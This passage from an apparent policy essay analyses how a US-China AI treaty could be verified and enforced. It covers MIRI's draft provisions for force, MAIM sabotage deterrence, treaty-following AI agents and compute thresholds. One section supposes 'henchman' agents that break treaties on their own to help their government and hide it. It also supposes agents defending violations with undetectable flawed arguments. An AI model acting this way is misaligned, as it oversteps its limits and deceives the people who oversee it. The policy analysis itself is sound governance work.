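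Parallel measures involve no obligations to break and no text to read differently, but they could still reduce suspicion. Sheehan writes that without any information, each government will assume the other has abandoned safety to win the race. A detailed technical discussion cannot prove that Chinese officials are testing for a risk, but it can show whether they have thought seriously about it.

Parallel measures should work against accidents that would hurt the country that caused them. They do less to curb the temptation to press ahead while a rival holds back. Sheehan concedes that such measures may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. Governments could adapt faster if they had already agreed on some definitions, which is a reason to use the talks to compare what each side means by a dangerous capability or a serious incident.

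### Acting against a suspected violator

MIRI's draft would permit force to maintain a halt. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in an emergency the acting party must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

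The article does not define how strong evidence must be to count as credible, and the state that wants to act makes the first judgment. An Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it works by consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. Under the draft, a challenge inspection also requires consensus. If China refused to let inspectors into a suspected site, the Council could not order them in, and the United States would have to choose between accepting the uncertainty and acting alone.

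The pessimistic argument makes that choice more dangerous. Suppose an American president thinks a successful Chinese violation would be 99 times as harmful as a mistaken strike. If he compares only expected harm, he should strike whenever he puts the chance of a violation above 1 percent. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 strikes would hit a state that had complied. The danger of war with a nuclear power should make him far more cautious, but that danger would also weaken the threat of a strike if China really was cheating.

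The draft cites precedents including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Inspectors withdrew after the 2025 strikes, which made the facts harder to verify.

MIRI answers that states would act against a threat to their survival whatever a treaty said, so an agreement should state openly what might provoke them and limit how they act. Article XI sets short deadlines so that governments will wait for a ruling before using force. This is a reasonable defence of having rules, but Article XII would be safer if it specified the evidence needed for each kind of action and kept the accuser from judging its own case.

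The draft also makes it hard to leave. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Even after it leaves, others may act against it. Under older treaties, a government that could not accept its rival's reading could withdraw, as the United States did from the ABM Treaty. Under this draft, a government that withdrew would lose most of its AI industry. This would give both sides a strong reason to settle disputes over wording, but a government that doubted it could win such a dispute might never sign.

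### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that does not depend on an agreed text. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give a rival dominance. The attacker would begin with covert sabotage and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres.

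The powers would still need to know which projects would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name intelligence recursion as one, but they think some vagueness is useful. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive the cyberattack would have to be.

The comparison is weak in one respect, since a cyberattack that blacks out cities is obvious to everyone, while AI systems may take over research gradually. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence had a clear red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's views rather than the organisation's, adds that a rival could advance by small steps, none of which would clearly justify sabotage. The two governments could therefore disagree about MAIM's unwritten red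 line just as they could about a treaty, and they would have no commission in which to discuss it.

Sabotage may also be too weak to deter. According to *Refining MAIM*, Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run fails can resume from an earlier saved version. In exercises where players acted as the two governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. The state might as well continue, which is the problem Iklé saw in a response that only restores the balance.

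Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which slows its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if protection made projects resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would be left.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability would depend on how well each country can see the other's progress, whether it can sabotage that progress, and how long a dangerous project takes. It also notes that security should be weak enough for rival governments to look in but strong enough to stop others from stealing models. Inspections would be a better way to provide visibility than weak security, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead states to accept verification.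 Until then, threats of sabotage would rest on the same uncertain evidence as Article XII, without its limits on the use of force.

### AI agents that follow the treaty

Some disputes will concern what AI agents do rather than how developers train them. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their agents to carry out instructions except where an action would break a designated treaty. It is mainly concerned with "henchmen", its term for agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to law. Such an agent could break a treaty to help its government without being ordered to. Other states could not tell whether the government had intended the breach and was using the agent as an excuse, and they would often assume it had.

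AI henchmen would also be useful to a government that wanted to cheat. They have no career or foreign bank account to lose, and they are less likely than human officials to object or to tell a journalist.

An AI agent that follows a treaty has to interpret it, often in seconds. Agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or the parties could write special rules and create a body to settle disputes. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the two sides could test agents on many cases until both accepted the answers, even if they could not confirm that an agent reasoned as a human lawyer would. It would leave final authority over interpretation with independent human experts.

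Testing the agents could be valuable even if nobody ever deployed them. If Chinese and American negotiators put 500 hypothetical cases to the same agent and disagreed about 40 of its answers, they would have a list of ambiguities to settle before signing. But testing would also make constructive ambiguity harder. An agent that must act has to choose one reading of a clause that diplomats left open, and a deal that depends on that clause staying open may collapse once both sides see which reading the agent chooses.

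Agreement on the test cases would not guarantee agreement on new ones. The parties would also have to verify that the agents in use were the ones they had tested. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that current agents are too unreliable for the task, and that a sufficiently skilled one might defend a violation with legal arguments whose flaws nobody could detect. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, so it would not settle what counts as a training run or stop a company from conducting a forbidden one. Its most likely use is in narrower agreements that limit what the agents themselves do, such as a ban on attacking hospitals' computer networks.

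### What better design could do, and what it would cost

A monitored margin below the limit would make disputes over counting less urgent, if the margin were wider than the likely disagreement. In the earlier example, four ways of counting the same model's compute gave totals from 7 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, on both sides of a limit of 10^26. If monitoring began at 4 × 10^25, inspectors would already be present whichever reading was right.

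MIRI's draft requires monitoring of training runs from 10^22 operations and prohibits runs above 10^24. This hundredfold margin is very wide, but even it would not last indefinitely. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 4.2 years, a run at the bottom of the margin could achieve what had required a run at the top when the agreement began (3^4.2 ≈ 100).

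A wide margin burdens people who are doing nothing wrong. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, roughly what MIRI says a well-funded university laboratory has, could perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days at 40 percent efficiency. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve such a run. Each government could delay the other's ordinary research and would learn more about it, which would increase the fear of spying that Daley describes.

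Scheduled revisions would keep a limit from becoming obsolete. In MIRI's design, the head of the technical body could also change key thresholds in an emergency, but the change would need the Executive Council's approval to last beyond 30 days. Such revisions would create uncertainty. Developers might rush to start large runs before a planned reduction, and a company could lose months of work if an emergency change came in the middle of a run. A government whose company was about to finish first would suspect that its rival had influenced the timing of the change.

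Agreed interpretations are less burdensome, and they are the only one of these remedies that removes an ambiguity in the text rather than limiting the damage it does. A standing commission could publish rulings on recurring questions, such as when synthetic data counts towards a model's total. Negotiating these rulings takes time, and developers learn from each one exactly how far they can go. The parties should therefore settle in advance the terms that determine what is banned, and leave borderline cases to the commission as they arise.

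Baker and colleagues suggest a step-by-step approach to ambiguous findings. The parties could extend it to penalties by making their responses more severe as their confidence in a violation grows. They could act on doubtful evidence but would reserve severe penalties, such as the loss of chips, for confirmed violations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends avoiding large jumps in severity, making clear which violations lead to escalation, and giving both sides a way to step back. An innocent state would then have several chances to clear itself before it suffered serious harm.

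But a guilty state would gain time. If a dispute passed through four steps of five days each, the data centre in the accounting example could perform almost 7 × 10^25 operations by the end. This might be acceptable under a limit of 10^26, because a run that began with the dispute would not yet have reached it. Under a limit of 10^24, the state could have finished dozens of forbidden runs. A strict halt would therefore need to suspend the disputed work near the start of the process, before anyone knew whether it was a violation, and compensate the operator if it was not.
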